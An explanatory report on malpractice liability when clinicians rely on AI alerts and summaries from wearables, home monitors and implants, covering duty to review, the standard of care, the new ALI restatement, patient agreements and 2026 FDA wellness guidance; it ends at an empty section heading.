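# Malpractice liability when clinicians act on AI-processed data from wearables, home monitors and implants

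## How home data reach a clinician and what a malpractice claim must prove

Medical malpractice is negligent care that injures a patient, and malpractice law determines when the clinician must pay for the injury. The information in such disputes used to come almost entirely from inside the clinic, from sources such as examinations, blood tests and scans. Patients now supply some of it from home. Watches record heart rhythm, sensors under the skin track glucose, cuffs measure blood pressure, and implanted heart devices transmit data. *Health Care 2025* (Saxon, 2025) reports that one in three Americans owns a consumer wearable.

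Patient-generated health data are health readings that a patient collects outside the clinic with a wearable, home device or app. Remote patient monitoring is a narrower term for a clinical service in which a patient's device sends readings to a clinic that has agreed to review them. Clinicians seldom read the raw data. Software condenses the data into an AI alert, which is an automated notice of a reading or pattern the software classes as abnormal, or an AI summary, which is a short text or score drawn from many readings. If a patient has a stroke after an alert that nobody opened, or is given an unnecessary drug after a false one, a court has to decide who is liable, using rules that developed around one doctor treating one patient.

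The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and investigates for Congress, published *Wearable Technologies*, a main source on the technology, in August 2026. GAO defined wearables as devices worn on the body or clothing, usually for long periods, with sensors and at least one health function that could be useful to a clinician. The definition includes glucose sensors but excludes surgically implanted devices, blood pressure monitors meant for a single reading, and mental health devices such as chatbots.

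GAO's staff reviewed 95 articles on the technology and 32 on policy, visited sites around Boston, held two discussion groups and conducted 27 semi-structured interviews in April and May 2025. They spoke to six academics, seven associations, seven companies, clinicians from five health care facilities, and two federal agencies. GAO warns that the interview findings do not generalize to those groups, and the report's phrase "some stakeholders" can mean only two. The report is therefore much more useful for understanding how the devices work and what concerns the people involved with them than for estimating how often things go wrong. The interviews also took place before federal regulators loosened their policy on wellness products in January 2026.

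### From the sensor to the clinician

Suppose a man of 70 wears a watch to bed, and at two in the morning his pulse turns irregular. The watch shines light into his skin and infers his pulse from changes in blood flow. The wrist is a comfortable place to wear a sensor, but readings there are less accurate than at the chest or a fingertip. Most wellness devices also sample only periodically, to save resources for their other functions, so they miss an irregular spell that starts and stops between samples. Certain single-purpose medical devices record continuously. Wearers also introduce errors. One manufacturer told GAO that some users put its wrist sensor on the upper arm.

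The maker's algorithm then converts the light signal into a heart rate, and the heart rate into a judgment such as "possible atrial fibrillation", an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. Some of the heavier analysis runs on computers outside the watch. These algorithms are proprietary, so the clinician usually cannot see how the software reached its judgment. An algorithm can also get worse over time as patients or diseases come to differ from those in its training data, and medical associations told GAO that such a decline could go unnoticed for long periods. A wrong number produced at this stage looks the same as a correct one to anyone who sees it later. In 2026 a manufacturer recalled several models of glucose sensor that gave falsely low readings, after reports of 860 serious injuries and seven deaths.

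The watch then has to send the reading through a phone or a cloud service. *Mitigating Clinician Information Overload* (Shetgaonkar, Arora and colleagues, 2025) notes that flat batteries and dropped connections leave gaps in the record. Sometimes the patient has to upload the readings. The Department of Veterans Affairs built a phone app that lets patients do this between appointments, but its officials told GAO that patients do not always do so. A reading may also arrive intact but late. The clinic may receive the record of the two o'clock episode on Thursday, when it would have been useful on Monday.

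Software then merges the watch data with readings from other devices and with the patient's medical record. Devices use different formats, and readings can be hard to interpret without context, since a pulse of 130 means something different on a staircase than in bed. Shetgaonkar and colleagues, who all work at Google, suggest that generative AI could help clean such data and even fill in missing values. They surveyed possibilities and did not test a system. Filling in values calls for some legal caution because, unless the software marks them, neither the clinician nor a later court can tell them from values a sensor measured.

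The clinician may see an alert, a summary, or neither. GAO describes devices that collect millions of data points on one patient over several months but have no effective alert for a likely disease. Language models write new sentences instead of copying old ones, so their summaries can omit an episode or describe it with more certainty than the tracing supports. Shetgaonkar and colleagues recommend that the software link its statements to the underlying record and log its inputs and outputs. In a lawsuit, that log would also be the best evidence of what the clinician was shown.

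The clinician reads the result alongside the patient's history, test results and reported symptoms. One clinician told GAO that a single-lead tracing from a watch can be a preliminary sign of atrial fibrillation and a reason to call the patient in. The clinician would then use a standard 12-lead electrocardiogram to make the diagnosis.

### Four sources, and what the clinician knows about each

Patients choose and buy consumer wearables on their own. The data may reach the clinic as an upload, a screenshot or a remark at the end of an appointment, and the clinician may never have heard of the device. A prescribed home monitor, such as a glucose sensor or a cardiac patch, has a clinical purpose. Someone at the clinic expects its readings, and the clinic has often set up a dashboard to receive them.

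Pacemakers once only kept the heart in rhythm, but they can now also send recordings to a cardiologist, who may spot a dangerous rhythm before the patient feels anything. The patient cannot set the implant aside, but the transmission can still fail. GAO's findings do not cover implanted heart devices.

General AI assistants differ from all of these because they pass on an interpretation. A patient connects watch data to an assistant, perhaps adds some laboratory results, and brings the answer to the appointment. The clinician may see a conclusion without any of the readings behind it, from a product that nobody at the clinic chose or checked. Saxon expects patients to arrive often with a self-diagnosis made with the help of language models in consumer software. A careful clinician can ask for the readings, but the patient may have only the assistant's text.

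### Medical devices and wellness devices

US law classifies these products by what the maker intends them for, not by the quality of the sensor. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease as medical devices. The maker normally has to submit evidence to the FDA before selling a medical device, although the law exempts some lower-risk devices. The FDA does not review wellness devices, which are sold only to support healthy living. The agency can infer the maker's intention from labels, advertising, other statements and the product's design.

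A watch's atrial fibrillation detector may be a medical function under FDA oversight while its fitness functions are not. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance so that products that estimate blood pressure, oxygen saturation or blood glucose without piercing the skin may count as general wellness products. Before that, it had sent warning letters to several makers whose "wellness" features it considered medical. One maker disputed the finding and later changed its marketing language. According to news reports that GAO cites, the dispute was still going on in May 2026.

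For a clinician, the practical difference between wellness devices and FDA-reviewed devices is the evidence that their readings are accurate. Makers of wellness devices don't have to publish how they tested a product or what they found, and people in several of the groups that GAO interviewed thought FDA-reviewed devices might be more accurate and precise. Any wearable can inform a clinical decision, whatever its maker intended. In a malpractice claim, the court will ask whether a competent clinician would have relied on the reading, checked it or set it aside. FDA review is relevant to that question but doesn't settle it.

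### What the patient has to prove

A patient must prove four elements to win a malpractice claim: the clinician owed the patient a duty of care, the clinician breached that duty by falling below the standard of care, the breach caused an injury, and the injury is damage that the law compensates.

In another invented case, a cardiology clinic enrolls a 66-year-old woman in remote monitoring after a fainting spell. On March 3 the software sends an AI alert for atrial fibrillation to an inbox whose usual reader is on leave. On March 12 the woman has a stroke that leaves her right arm weak. Someone opens the alert on March 14.

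Duty is easy to prove here. Hall's *Adaptation of Tort Law to Modern Health Care Delivery* explains that professional responsibility begins when a provider undertakes a patient's care, and this clinic had undertaken hers and had also agreed to read her data. Duty would be harder to prove if she had sent a watch tracing that the clinic had not requested. To prove breach, she needs a cardiologist to testify that a competent monitoring service would have opened such an alert well before March 12. To prove causation, she must show that prompt treatment, probably with a blood thinner, would more likely than not have prevented the stroke. The damage is her weak arm, her medical bills and any lost wages. If the stroke had come an hour after the alert, the claim would very likely fail even though the clinic had been just as careless, because nobody could have acted in time.

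The elements also help with GAO's example of uncertainty about liability. A wearable detects an irregular heartbeat, the clinician does not confirm a heart condition, and the patient later has a heart attack. GAO says it is unclear whether the clinician or facility could be liable. The answer depends partly on what the clinician did, which the example leaves out. A clinician who examined the patient, ran a proper electrocardiogram and arranged the follow-up that competent colleagues would expect has a good defense despite the heart attack. If the clinician ignored the notice, the defense is weaker, but the patient must still connect the irregular heartbeat to the heart attack. It remains unclear how much follow-up a notice from a watch calls for.

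The law is less suited to cases in which several people may be at fault. In the stroke case, the fault might lie with the person on leave, the doctor who arranged no cover, the manager who set up one inbox, or the company whose software sent the alert there. According to Hall, when clinicians share a patient, courts consider separately whether each one was negligent. Claims against a device's maker fall under product liability law instead.

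### Custom, competence and the expert witness

The standard of care is the care a reasonably competent clinician in the same field would give in the same circumstances. Jurors do not know how cardiologists handle alerts, so the patient's lawyer calls a cardiologist to explain, and the defense usually calls another who disagrees. Healthcare Perspectives Blog's *A New Standard of Care for Medical Liability* (2025) describes New Jersey's model instruction, which requires jurors to take the standard from the expert testimony and not guess at it. Some mistakes are obvious enough that jurors need no expert to recognize them. A lawyer might argue that leaving an alert unopened for eleven days is one of them, but that would be risky because jurors need a clinician to explain how quickly a clinic should open different kinds of alerts.

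Depending on the legal test, the experts may have to say either what clinicians in the field usually do or what a reasonable clinician would have done. Under the reasonableness test, which most defendants outside medicine face, common practice is evidence of what is reasonable but does not settle the question. Courts long judged doctors by custom instead, on the theory that lay jurors should not condemn a whole profession's methods and that doctors could be trusted to put patients before profit.

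Peters (2024), in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care*, shows that states disagree on whether customary practice sets the standard of care. Nebraska's supreme court still looked to custom in 2018, and Wisconsin's in 2017 affirmed a decision that did not require scientific proof that customary care worked. Wyoming's court, however, held in 1981 that negligence is not excused by being common. Peters counted 21 jurisdictions, roughly 40 percent, that had rejected custom or endorsed a reasonable-physician test by 2000, and cites a later memorandum on jury instructions that puts them in the majority. Stewart and Peck (2025), in *A Bridge Too Far*, say that every US jurisdiction's pattern jury instructions now use a reasonable-provider standard.

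That last count looks too high because it includes New Jersey, where the instruction refers to the knowledge and skill "normally possessed and used by the average physician", which sounds much like custom. The count is also not independent of the majority figure, because Stewart wrote the memorandum that Peters cites. Peters, who advised the drafters of the new standard and supports it, concedes that confusing and conflicting language makes a precise count almost impossible.

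The choice of legal test matters more for home data than for, say, appendicitis. Clinicians and industry representatives told GAO that most medical facilities have not built wearables into their systems and routines, so in many places there is hardly any custom to prove. Even in older fields, Peters notes, experts often cannot know what share of their colleagues would have acted as the defendant did. Where a custom does exist, it may be a bad one. Suppose nine in ten cardiology practices never open the tracings patients send them. A strict custom test would protect those nine from liability for ignoring the tracings, while the tenth, which has begun to act on them, would be departing from custom.

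### What the new restatement says

The American Law Institute (ALI), a private body of judges, law professors and practicing lawyers, publishes "restatements", systematic accounts of judge-made law that courts often follow but need not. In May 2024 its members approved the first restatement devoted to medical malpractice. The institute's catalogue entry, *Torts*, lists 15 sections and offers the volume for sale, though writers on the subject were still quoting drafts in early 2026.

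Under Section 5, a provider must show the care, skill and knowledge that comparable providers would regard as competent in similar circumstances. This standard differs from custom because the comments to the section accept that common practice may fall short of what doctors themselves consider competent. When it does, a provider has no defense in the fact that many others do the same. *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, a February 2025 article in the medical journal *JAMA*, describes a shift away from strict reliance on custom and says that juries can sometimes override customary practice.

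"Override" needs a qualification. Hall (2026), one of the restatement's three surviving reporters (drafters), insists in *In Defense of Using Medical Practice Guidelines Defensively* that the measure remains what professionals regard as competent. Where professionals agree on how to do something, jurors may not substitute their own view. So a patient of one of those nine cardiology practices could win if an expert persuaded the jury that cardiologists themselves consider it poor care to leave tracings unopened, but not merely because the jurors thought so.

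In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Washington Supreme Court found an eye doctor negligent for not testing a 32-year-old woman for glaucoma, although the specialty did not routinely test patients under 40, for whom the risk was about one in 25,000. The restatement's comments treat the case as an anomaly. Washington's courts still leave room for professional judgment. In March 2026, the same court rejected a challenge to a jury instruction on a physician's exercise of judgment, as Riley (2026) reported in *Wash. Justices OK Jury Instruction In TB Malpractice Case*.

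Section 5 also lists circumstances that affect the standard of care. Those that closely fit home monitoring include the state of medical knowledge at the time, the resources available in the setting, and anything the provider told the patient or the public about its level of care. A rural practice with one nurse would not have to match a hospital's monitoring center. If a clinic advertises round-the-clock review, though, that claim helps set the standard by which a jury will judge the clinic.

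In *Medical Malpractice Coming Changes and Their Impact on Psychiatry*, Kaye and Appelbaum (2025) note that the restatement does not bind a state until its courts or legislature adopt it, though they expect adoption eventually. According to The ALI Adviser, the US Supreme Court cited the restatement in March 2026 in *Chiles v. Salazar*, and Justice Jackson's dissent quoted section 5. But that was a free-speech case about a Colorado law on conversion therapy, and it did not settle the malpractice standard for any state.

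The most disputed provision is Section 6's treatment of practice guidelines. The section keeps the general rule that a patient proves breach through a qualified expert. But a doctor who followed a relevant and authoritative guideline can offer that as sufficient evidence of proper care, while a patient cannot prove negligence merely by showing that the doctor departed from one. In Hall's example, a doctor follows a federal task force's advice to give a low-risk woman a mammogram every two years, and 20 months after her last one she is found to have advanced breast cancer. Even if her expert prefers yearly screening, the guideline alone is enough for the doctor's case to reach a jury. If she has no expert and relies only on a cancer society's recommendation of yearly screening, her claim fails.

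Stewart and Peck, who represent plaintiffs, object that this protects doctors who follow guidelines but gives patients no matching benefit when doctors depart from them, and say that no case has ever treated guidelines this way. Hall answers that several approaches may each be competent, so departing from one proves little, and that doctors will usually need an expert anyway to show that a guideline applies and that they followed it. That need for an expert makes the provision less drastic than its critics fear. The critics have the stronger argument on case law, because Hall offers one federal appeals decision as direct support and the reporters acknowledge that the rule rests more on general principles than on extensive precedent.

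## Deciding what data to accept and when a duty to review begins

A doctor owes every patient a duty of care, but that does not oblige the doctor to read everything the patient's devices record. A duty to review is an obligation to look at particular data within a reasonable time and respond as a competent clinician would. With an existing patient, a court may well treat a failure to look as a question of breach rather than duty, and use expert testimony to decide whether a competent clinician would have looked. Either way, much depends on how the data reached the clinic and what the clinic led the patient to expect. A clinic can influence both by deciding in advance which data it will accept.

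### What courts have decided

Sharon Hall (2024), a risk consultant at an insurer and not the Hall who helped draft the restatement, wrote *Wearable Device Technology in Health Care* for the Washington State Medical Association's magazine. She reported that current resources pointed to no case law on wearables, so it was unclear whether monitoring a patient's own device creates a physician-patient relationship with a duty of care. She thought a duty may exist once a wearable is part of the patient's plan of care.

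*The Virtual Physician*, a 2024 Canadian law review article by Patrinos, reports much the same result, with no cases found in a November 2023 search of a Canadian legal database for "remote patient monitoring" and "liability". That search could have missed relevant cases, since a judgment about an unread heart monitor might not use the phrase "remote patient monitoring". General web searches found no later ruling on a clinician's duty to read wearable data, but they could easily miss an unpublished trial ruling or a confidential settlement. Malpractice insurers have, however, described two disputes over heart monitors that cardiologists prescribed. Until a court rules on wearable data, lawyers will have to argue from older cases about test results, phone calls and offers of help.

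### Four ways data reach the clinic

The case for a duty to review is strong when a patient shows the doctor a watch reading at an appointment. The reading becomes part of the history, much like a complaint of chest pain, and taking a history is a basic part of diagnosis. The duty is fairly modest and requires the doctor to look at the reading, ask about symptoms and decide whether to confirm it. ECRI, a patient-safety organization, advises in *Utilizing Data from Wearable Devices* that clinicians check such readings against a clinical assessment before starting or changing a care plan.

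Cassavar (2025), a cardiologist and medical director at the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, describes a patient who reports that a watch detected atrial fibrillation last week but has no tracing to show. The patient's account can still be reason enough for an electrocardiogram. The duty to review would not normally extend to eight months of other readings on the phone that nobody has mentioned.

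A malpractice claim is weakest when a patient sends months of files that nobody requested. Suppose a patient uploads seven months of pulse and sleep data with the note "for my file", and the only irregular episode is on day 140. He would need an expert to testify that competent family doctors read such files in full, and few could honestly do so. ECRI lists as an open question whether physicians are liable for data from a device they neither prescribed nor recommended. A sender who is not the clinic's patient must also prove that someone there had taken on his care.

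A message sent with the file can change the answer. If the man writes that his watch keeps showing atrial fibrillation and that he nearly fainted on Tuesday, he has reported a symptom, and the clinic has to treat his message like any other about fainting. *Treating physician owed duty to patient who suffered stroke symptoms after procedure* (Professional Negligence Law Reporter, 2023) describes a comparable case involving a phone call. Joyce Doheny was in hospital with stroke-like symptoms after Scott Shapiro had performed a procedure on her heart, and a critical care doctor phoned Shapiro to ask for his thoughts. Doheny's husband later sued, alleging that Shapiro should have raised the possibility of a rare complication and advised a prompt CT scan. According to the journal, Shapiro owed her a duty as her treating physician.

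The caller, though, had told Shapiro about a particular emergency in a patient he had recently treated. But nobody learns anything from a file of pulse readings until somebody opens it. Once a clinician opens it and sees an alarming tracing, the defense that nobody asked for the file is much weaker.

Whether a duty to review exists is hardest to predict when data transfers automatically into the medical record. The clinic or its parent hospital agreed to the connection, so the patient may reasonably suppose that someone reads the data, while the clinic may think it is only being stored. A jury would consider what the clinic had told the patient, and whether abnormal readings went to a clinician's inbox or to a tab that nobody had reason to open. Branding might matter too. Terry and Wiley, in *Liability for Mobile Health and Wearable Technologies* (2016), note that health care providers or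 their business partners may develop some consumer apps. A patient who connects a watch through an app with the hospital's name on it has a better argument for a duty to review than one who used the watchmaker's app.

Canadian courts have ruled on how doctors handled results that arrived after the patient had left. Patrinos cites *Braun Estate v. Vaughan* (2000), in which Manitoba's Court of Appeal required physicians to have "reasonably effective" systems for reviewing test results and following up. *Ontario Court of Appeal denies appeal of emergency room doctor held liable* (Carolino, 2026) describes a more recent case, in which an emergency doctor received a radiologist's report on a patient with severe abdominal pain and did not call the patient back to the hospital. The patient died, and in 2025 the appeal court upheld the finding that the doctor had breached the standard of care. Because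 both cases concerned medical test results, they give good support for a duty to read a blood pressure feed that the clinic asked for, but very little for a duty to read step counts.

When the clinic prescribes the device and enrolls the patient in monitoring, the duty to review is hard to dispute, because the clinic chose to collect the data and told the patient it would use them. The American College of Cardiology's *Failure to Address Cardiac Event Monitor Findings Increases Risk of Death* (2026) describes a closed claim from The Doctors Company. A patient developed complete heart block during surgery, and a cardiologist ordered an event monitor, which records abnormal rhythms at home. The monitor recorded many episodes of ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially dangerous rhythm.

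The clinic uploaded the findings three weeks later, but the cardiologist did not review them until six weeks later. Staff left the patient a voicemail saying the monitor showed no new changes. The patient had already walked out of one appointment because of the long wait, and the next available one was three months away. Before that date, the patient had a heart attack and died a few days later.

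The commentary criticizes the delay, the voicemail and the handling of the missed appointment. It assumes the cardiologist had to read the monitor. It does not state whether the insurer paid. The defense could have disputed causation because the patient had severely narrowed coronary arteries.

*Risks Associated with Remote Patient Monitoring Systems*, from another malpractice insurer, COPIC, describes a grievance in which nobody seems to have disputed the duty to review either. In March 2025 a 61-year-old woman complained that her cardiologist had neglected arrhythmias recorded by a portable heart monitor he had prescribed, and that this had led to her stroke. He answered that he reviewed all reports on a "bi-weekly" basis and that his physician assistants reviewed critical events daily. No court had decided the matter, but the exchange suggests that once a clinic has prescribed a device,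 the parties will argue about how often staff checked the data and whether that was often enough. The term "bi-weekly" is best left out of patient agreements because it can mean twice a week or every two weeks.

### Whether monitoring itself creates a duty

Some clinicians worry that reviewing wearable data once commits them to reviewing it indefinitely. The worry has a basis in an old legal rule that a person who volunteers to help protect someone else may have to do so with reasonable care, even if they had no obligation to start. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2013) describes how an Indiana appeals court applied this reasoning in *Medtronic v. Malander*. Representatives of Medtronic, a device maker, gave technical help directly to a surgeon, and the patient alleged that their information was faulty. Medtronic argued that it owed no duty of care, but the court held that because the company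 had volunteered the help, it had to give it in a reasonable and prudent manner.

Suppose a clinic has no obligation to read a patient's watch data but begins reading them every Monday. Under the reasoning in *Malander*, it must then read them with reasonable care. The patient can also argue that she stopped calling about her palpitations because she knew the clinic was checking. This argument is persuasive, but it applies only to the review the clinic took on. Reading the data on Mondays does not commit the clinic to continuous monitoring, and a doctor who looks at one tracing in March has not promised to read the tracings that arrive in April. The greater danger arises when a routine lapses, for example if the clinic reads the data every week for six months and then stops without telling the patient.

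*Malander* is also an imperfect precedent because it concerned a manufacturer helping a surgeon. A clinic already has a relationship with its patient, so it can seldom defend itself as a mere volunteer. The rule does, to some degree, penalize clinics that review data and spare those that refuse it. But a clinic that tells patients what it will review, and then reviews it competently, has done what it undertook to do, and a clinic that refuses all data can still be liable for mishandling the symptoms patients report.

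### A vendor's claim about its dashboard

Guava Health's *Understanding Your Medico-Legal Position* (2026) is more reassuring. It tells doctors that another provider's results do not become their responsibility by appearing on Guava's dashboard, which gathers medical records, laboratory results and wearable data and uses AI to pick out trends. Guava relies on the maxim "you order it, you own it", meaning that the physician who orders a test must review the result, act on it and communicate it. Guava says the American Medical Association (AMA) has endorsed this maxim.

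The maxim is sensible for a blood test that a specialist ordered and a family doctor happens to see. It helps much less with a consumer watch, because no doctor ordered the readings, so the maxim gives no reason to excuse the doctor who sees them. Guava also supports the maxim largely with administrative sources, including AMA guidance, laboratory regulations and a Veterans Affairs directive. These help to decide who should receive a result, but a malpractice court would ask what a competent doctor would have done after seeing it.

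Guava concedes that doctors must review data relevant to the conditions they are managing. In its example, a doctor who manages a patient's hypertension through the dashboard could breach their duty by overlooking blood pressure that climbs to critical levels over several weeks. Guava also considers a brief follow-up reasonable when a doctor notices a recent critical value that nobody seems to be dealing with. The claim that viewing data does not transfer responsibility for it therefore applies mainly to other providers' results, and gives little protection to a doctor who has asked a patient to share home readings.

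Guava's statement that trying out features creates no new legal obligations is more doubtful. If a doctor switches on a low-oxygen alert and tells the patient about it, the patient can reasonably expect someone to read it. Guava also promotes the dashboard as a way to catch problems earlier, and a patient's lawyer could cite that claim against a doctor who had the dashboard and missed the problem. Guava says its guide is general information, not legal advice, and no court has to follow it.

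### How much the uncertainty worries doctors

Clinicians, researchers, industry representatives and a medical association told GAO that they were uncertain about liability when wearables inform clinical decisions. GAO thinks this uncertainty may make clinicians and managers hesitant to adopt them. It gives the example of a notice of an irregular heartbeat that the clinician does not confirm. The example appears to assume that the clinician already knows of the notice, so it is mostly about the quality of the follow-up.

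GAO's other example is more relevant to the duty to review. A manufacturer said its wearable, which estimates fall risk from how a person walks, is not yet on the market because clinicians fear they could be responsible for acting on safety alerts their patients receive. That fear seems exaggerated if the alert goes only to the patient and the clinic never agreed to receive it, but more reasonable if the clinician recommended the device. The manufacturer's account is weak evidence because it comes from one company, which may also have had commercial reasons for not selling the product.

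With the medical education company Medscape, AMA (2026) surveyed 2,222 physicians online between January 15 and March 5, 2026, including 720 in the United States and about 300 in each of five other countries. The survey covered products that patients buy for themselves, such as watches and rings, and excluded prescribed devices. Physicians rated their concern about medical-legal liability on a five-point scale.

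| Country | Very or extremely concerned about liability | Already use wearable data in clinical workflows | Respondents in primary care |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 53% | 1% | 50% |
| Canada | 44% | 4% | 75% |
| United States | 43% | 6% | 63% |
| United Kingdom | 43% | 2% | 67% |
| Spain | 36% | 2% | 60% |
| Germany | 32% | 5% | 43% |

AMA suggests that French doctors' concern may help explain why so few of them use the country's payment schemes for digital monitoring. But across the six countries, concern and use are not consistently related. US physicians were the most likely to have built wearable data into their work, although 43% were very or extremely concerned. The samples also differ. Cardiologists, who use wearable data more than most doctors, made up 27% of the German respondents but only 7% of the Canadians. AMA gives no response rate, so it is hard to know whether doctors with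 strong views on wearables were more likely to answer.

In the AMA survey, the 85 physicians who already used wearable data in their workflows averaged 2.8 on liability concern, against 3.2 for everyone else. The AMA ranked 12 factors by how sharply they separated the two groups. The feasibility of discussing the data with patients came first, and liability came eleventh. Many doctors are clearly worried about being sued, but the survey gives little reason to think this is the main thing keeping them from using the data. It also measured their concern, not their actual risk of a claim.

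### Choosing an acceptance policy

A practice can refuse wearable data, look at them only during appointments, accept them from selected devices, or monitor patients continuously.

Refusing patients' device data limits what the clinic undertakes to do, but it does not stop patients from sending tracings or mentioning alerts. A doctor who will not look at a screen the patient holds out has declined part of the history. Refusal may also differ from what other doctors do. In the AMA survey, 86% of US respondents said they reviewed at least one type of wearable data at least sometimes. A patient's expert could cite that figure in a state that judges doctors by custom, although "at least sometimes" falls well short of a custom of reading everything that arrives.

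Looking at data only during appointments suits the way most doctors work, but a warning can stay on a patient's phone for months before a doctor sees it. The patient with the event monitor had a prescribed device, but the case still shows how badly a plan to discuss findings at the next appointment can fail. A practice with this policy still needs a quick way to handle urgent symptoms and a rule for staff who receive a tracing between visits.

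If the practice accepts only selected devices, its staff can learn the weaknesses of a few products. For example, O'Quinn, Desai and colleagues, in *Leveraging Apple Watch for Cardiovascular Care*, a 2024 American College of Cardiology guide, advise against relying on the watch in several situations, including fainting that may have a cardiac cause, the search for atrial fibrillation after a stroke, and any decision that depends on the finding, such as prescribing a blood thinner. Apple funded the guide, so its cautions are hard to dismiss as bias against the watch, and a doctor who ignored them could face difficult questions about it in cross-examination.

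When a clinic lists selected devices, patients may take the list as a recommendation and rely on it. Sharon Hall advises practices to examine the scientific evidence before using a device without FDA approval, and warns that clinicians must not accept anything of value for recommending one. GAO says that patients may make less use of devices the facility did not select.

Continuous monitoring offers the best chance of catching a problem between visits, but it also brings the largest duty. The malpractice insurer Coverys warns in *Wearable Technology Are You Prepared* that an unprepared organization risks claims for failure to monitor, missed detections and misdiagnosis. Patrinos does not expect courts to demand that physicians watch every data stream themselves. Physicians may delegate the work, but they remain responsible for the patient's care. A court would probably ask whether the staff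 had suitable training, clear ways to report problems and enough supervision. A practice should not offer continuous monitoring if it cannot cover its inbox when one nurse is on leave, however good the software is.

For most general practices, the most defensible policy is probably to review wearable data during appointments and to accept data between visits only from selected devices, for patients with a particular clinical need. Cassavar would accept data more freely. He no longer considers data overload a problem, provided the practice agrees with patients on what to send and gives staff clear roles in sorting it. When a patient sends him eight rhythm strips a day, he talks with the patient. His view carries some weight because his employer insures doctors against malpractice claims, but he argues from clinical experience and the benefits of patient engagement, not from data on how often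 such practices are sued.

### What the patient agreement should say

A written agreement helps to obtain the patient's informed consent and records what the clinic has undertaken to do. The clinic needs its own rules first. Michigan State Medical Society's *Remote Patient Monitoring* recommends written guidelines on when the practice will monitor the device, which staff will do it at each time, and when they will alert a clinician. The patient's version should match them. For home blood pressure readings, an illustrative clause might run:

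> A nurse reads your results between 9 a.m. and 4 p.m., Monday to Friday. Nobody reads them at night, on weekends or on public holidays. If you have chest pain, faint or have trouble speaking, call 911. Do not wait to hear from us, even if you have just sent a reading.

The agreement should also state which readings the clinic wants, who will receive them, and how soon the patient can expect a reply. O'Quinn and colleagues warn that a tracing sent to the wrong recipient will delay care. They suggest a practice transmission during the visit, which would also give the clinic some evidence that the patient knew how to use the system.

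The agreement should also state the device's limits in plain terms. The Apple Watch's irregular rhythm feature normally checks only about every two hours, when the wearer is still enough, and the watch cannot detect heart attacks. A patient who doesn't know this may take the lack of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong. Sharon Hall would also include the patient's responsibilities, the benefits and risks, the alternatives, and either side's right to stop using the device.

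How much the doctor must disclose depends on the jurisdiction. Some US states base the duty on what the medical profession would disclose, and others on what would matter to a patient's decision. Patrinos illustrates a risk worth disclosing with a French study that followed patients with implanted defibrillators for 15 months. The devices made inappropriate diagnoses in 9% of patients, and 36% of those patients received at least one inappropriate shock, or about 3% of the whole group. In an agreement about a watch, which cannot deliver a shock, the comparable risks are false alarms and missed episodes. Canadian doctors must also take reasonable steps to make sure the patient understands, so a signature from someone who struggles with smartphones may do little to prove that they understood.

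An agreement can limit what the clinic promises, but it cannot excuse careless work within those limits. American courts have often refused to enforce clauses in which patients give up the right to sue for negligent care. An agreement that excludes weekends may help the clinic when a reading arrives on Saturday night, but it will not help a nurse who opened a critical reading on Wednesday and did nothing. Generous promises can also hurt the clinic, because under the restatement a provider's statements about its level of care help set the standard. The clinic should also tell the patient in writing when monitoring ends and disconnect the feed that day. Otherwise the patient may keep sending readings to an inbox that nobody checks.

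## Choosing a device and its software

A clinic that accepts data only from certain devices should be able to explain why it chose them. If a patient sues over a missed or false alert, her lawyer will probably ask what the clinic knew about the product before relying on it. The clinic should know what the maker intends the product to do, whether the FDA has reviewed the sensor and each software function, how the product performed in similar patients, how it is known to fail, and how the maker will announce changes.

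*Digital health technology-specific risks for medical malpractice liability* (Rowland, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2022) predicts that a clinician who acts on wrong data is more likely to be liable if there was reason to suspect the data, such as a reading far out of line with the others or the clinician's knowledge that the app often collected bad data. The paper cites no ruling on the point. If the prediction is right, a clinic that finds a weakness in a device or its software and does nothing about it makes the patient's case easier to prove. A clinic that doesn't check is hardly safer, because an expert can testify about what a competent clinic would have found.

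### Intended use

A product's intended use covers its purpose, its users and the patients it is meant for. The FDA cleared the Apple Watch's irregular rhythm notification for people with no history of atrial fibrillation. Yet *Accuracy of the Apple watch for detection of AF* reports growing use of such devices to manage the condition in people who already have it. That study tested the notification in just 30 such patients, comparing it with their implanted monitors.

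Doctors may use a product outside its cleared purpose, but they then need a reason other than FDA clearance to trust it. A cardiologist who stops a blood thinner because the patient's watch has given no irregular-rhythm alerts is relying on the alert feature for a use the FDA did not clear.

Age can cause a similar mismatch. GAO quotes a notice in which the federal Medicare agency warns that a device's benefits and harms in older patients with several illnesses may not be well understood when the FDA authorizes it. A clinic whose monitored patients are mostly over 75 should ask how many people in that age group the maker tested the device on.

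### The 2026 guidance on wellness products

On January 6, 2026, the FDA replaced its 2019 policy on low-risk wellness products with *General Wellness* (2026), which covers products that makers intend only for general wellness and that pose little risk to anyone's safety. The agency does not intend to examine whether these products are medical devices or whether they comply with device rules.

The new allowance for sensors that estimate values such as blood pressure without piercing the skin applies only if the maker does not offer them for diagnosis or treatment, as a substitute for an FDA-authorized device, or as a guide to medical care. If the product displays values that resemble clinical ones, the maker should have validated them, although its own testing can be enough. One of the FDA's examples of a qualifying product is a wristband that reports sleep, pulse and blood pressure. A glucose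 monitor with microneedles does not qualify because it pierces the skin.

The maker's claims still matter. According to the National Law Review, the FDA sent the company WHOOP a warning letter in July 2025 about a blood pressure feature, citing its daily estimates and its promise of "medical grade" insights. Daily estimates might now be acceptable in a wellness product, but a "medical grade" claim would still disqualify a product from that category.

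Clinicians will probably see more blood pressure readings from wristbands as a result, and the numbers will look just like those from a cuff. The guidance warns that being covered by the policy does not establish that a product is safe or effective. People told GAO that, without the makers' test results, clinicians typically cannot judge whether a wellness device is suitable for clinical decisions. The FDA also does not intend to enforce its injury-reporting rules for these products, so a lack of reported injuries is poor evidence of safety. A clinic that wants to use a patient's wristband readings should first compare them with readings from a validated cuff, and should not change a drug dose based on the wristband alone.

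A wellness product may tell its user that being evaluated by a health professional could help, but the notice must not name a disease, call the reading abnormal or give a clinical threshold. A patient may therefore arrive with a notice that does not explain what was wrong, and the clinician will have to ask for the reading that triggered it.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*, the update only partly clarifies the regulation of sensors and AI applications such as wellness chatbots.

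### The 2026 guidance on decision-support software

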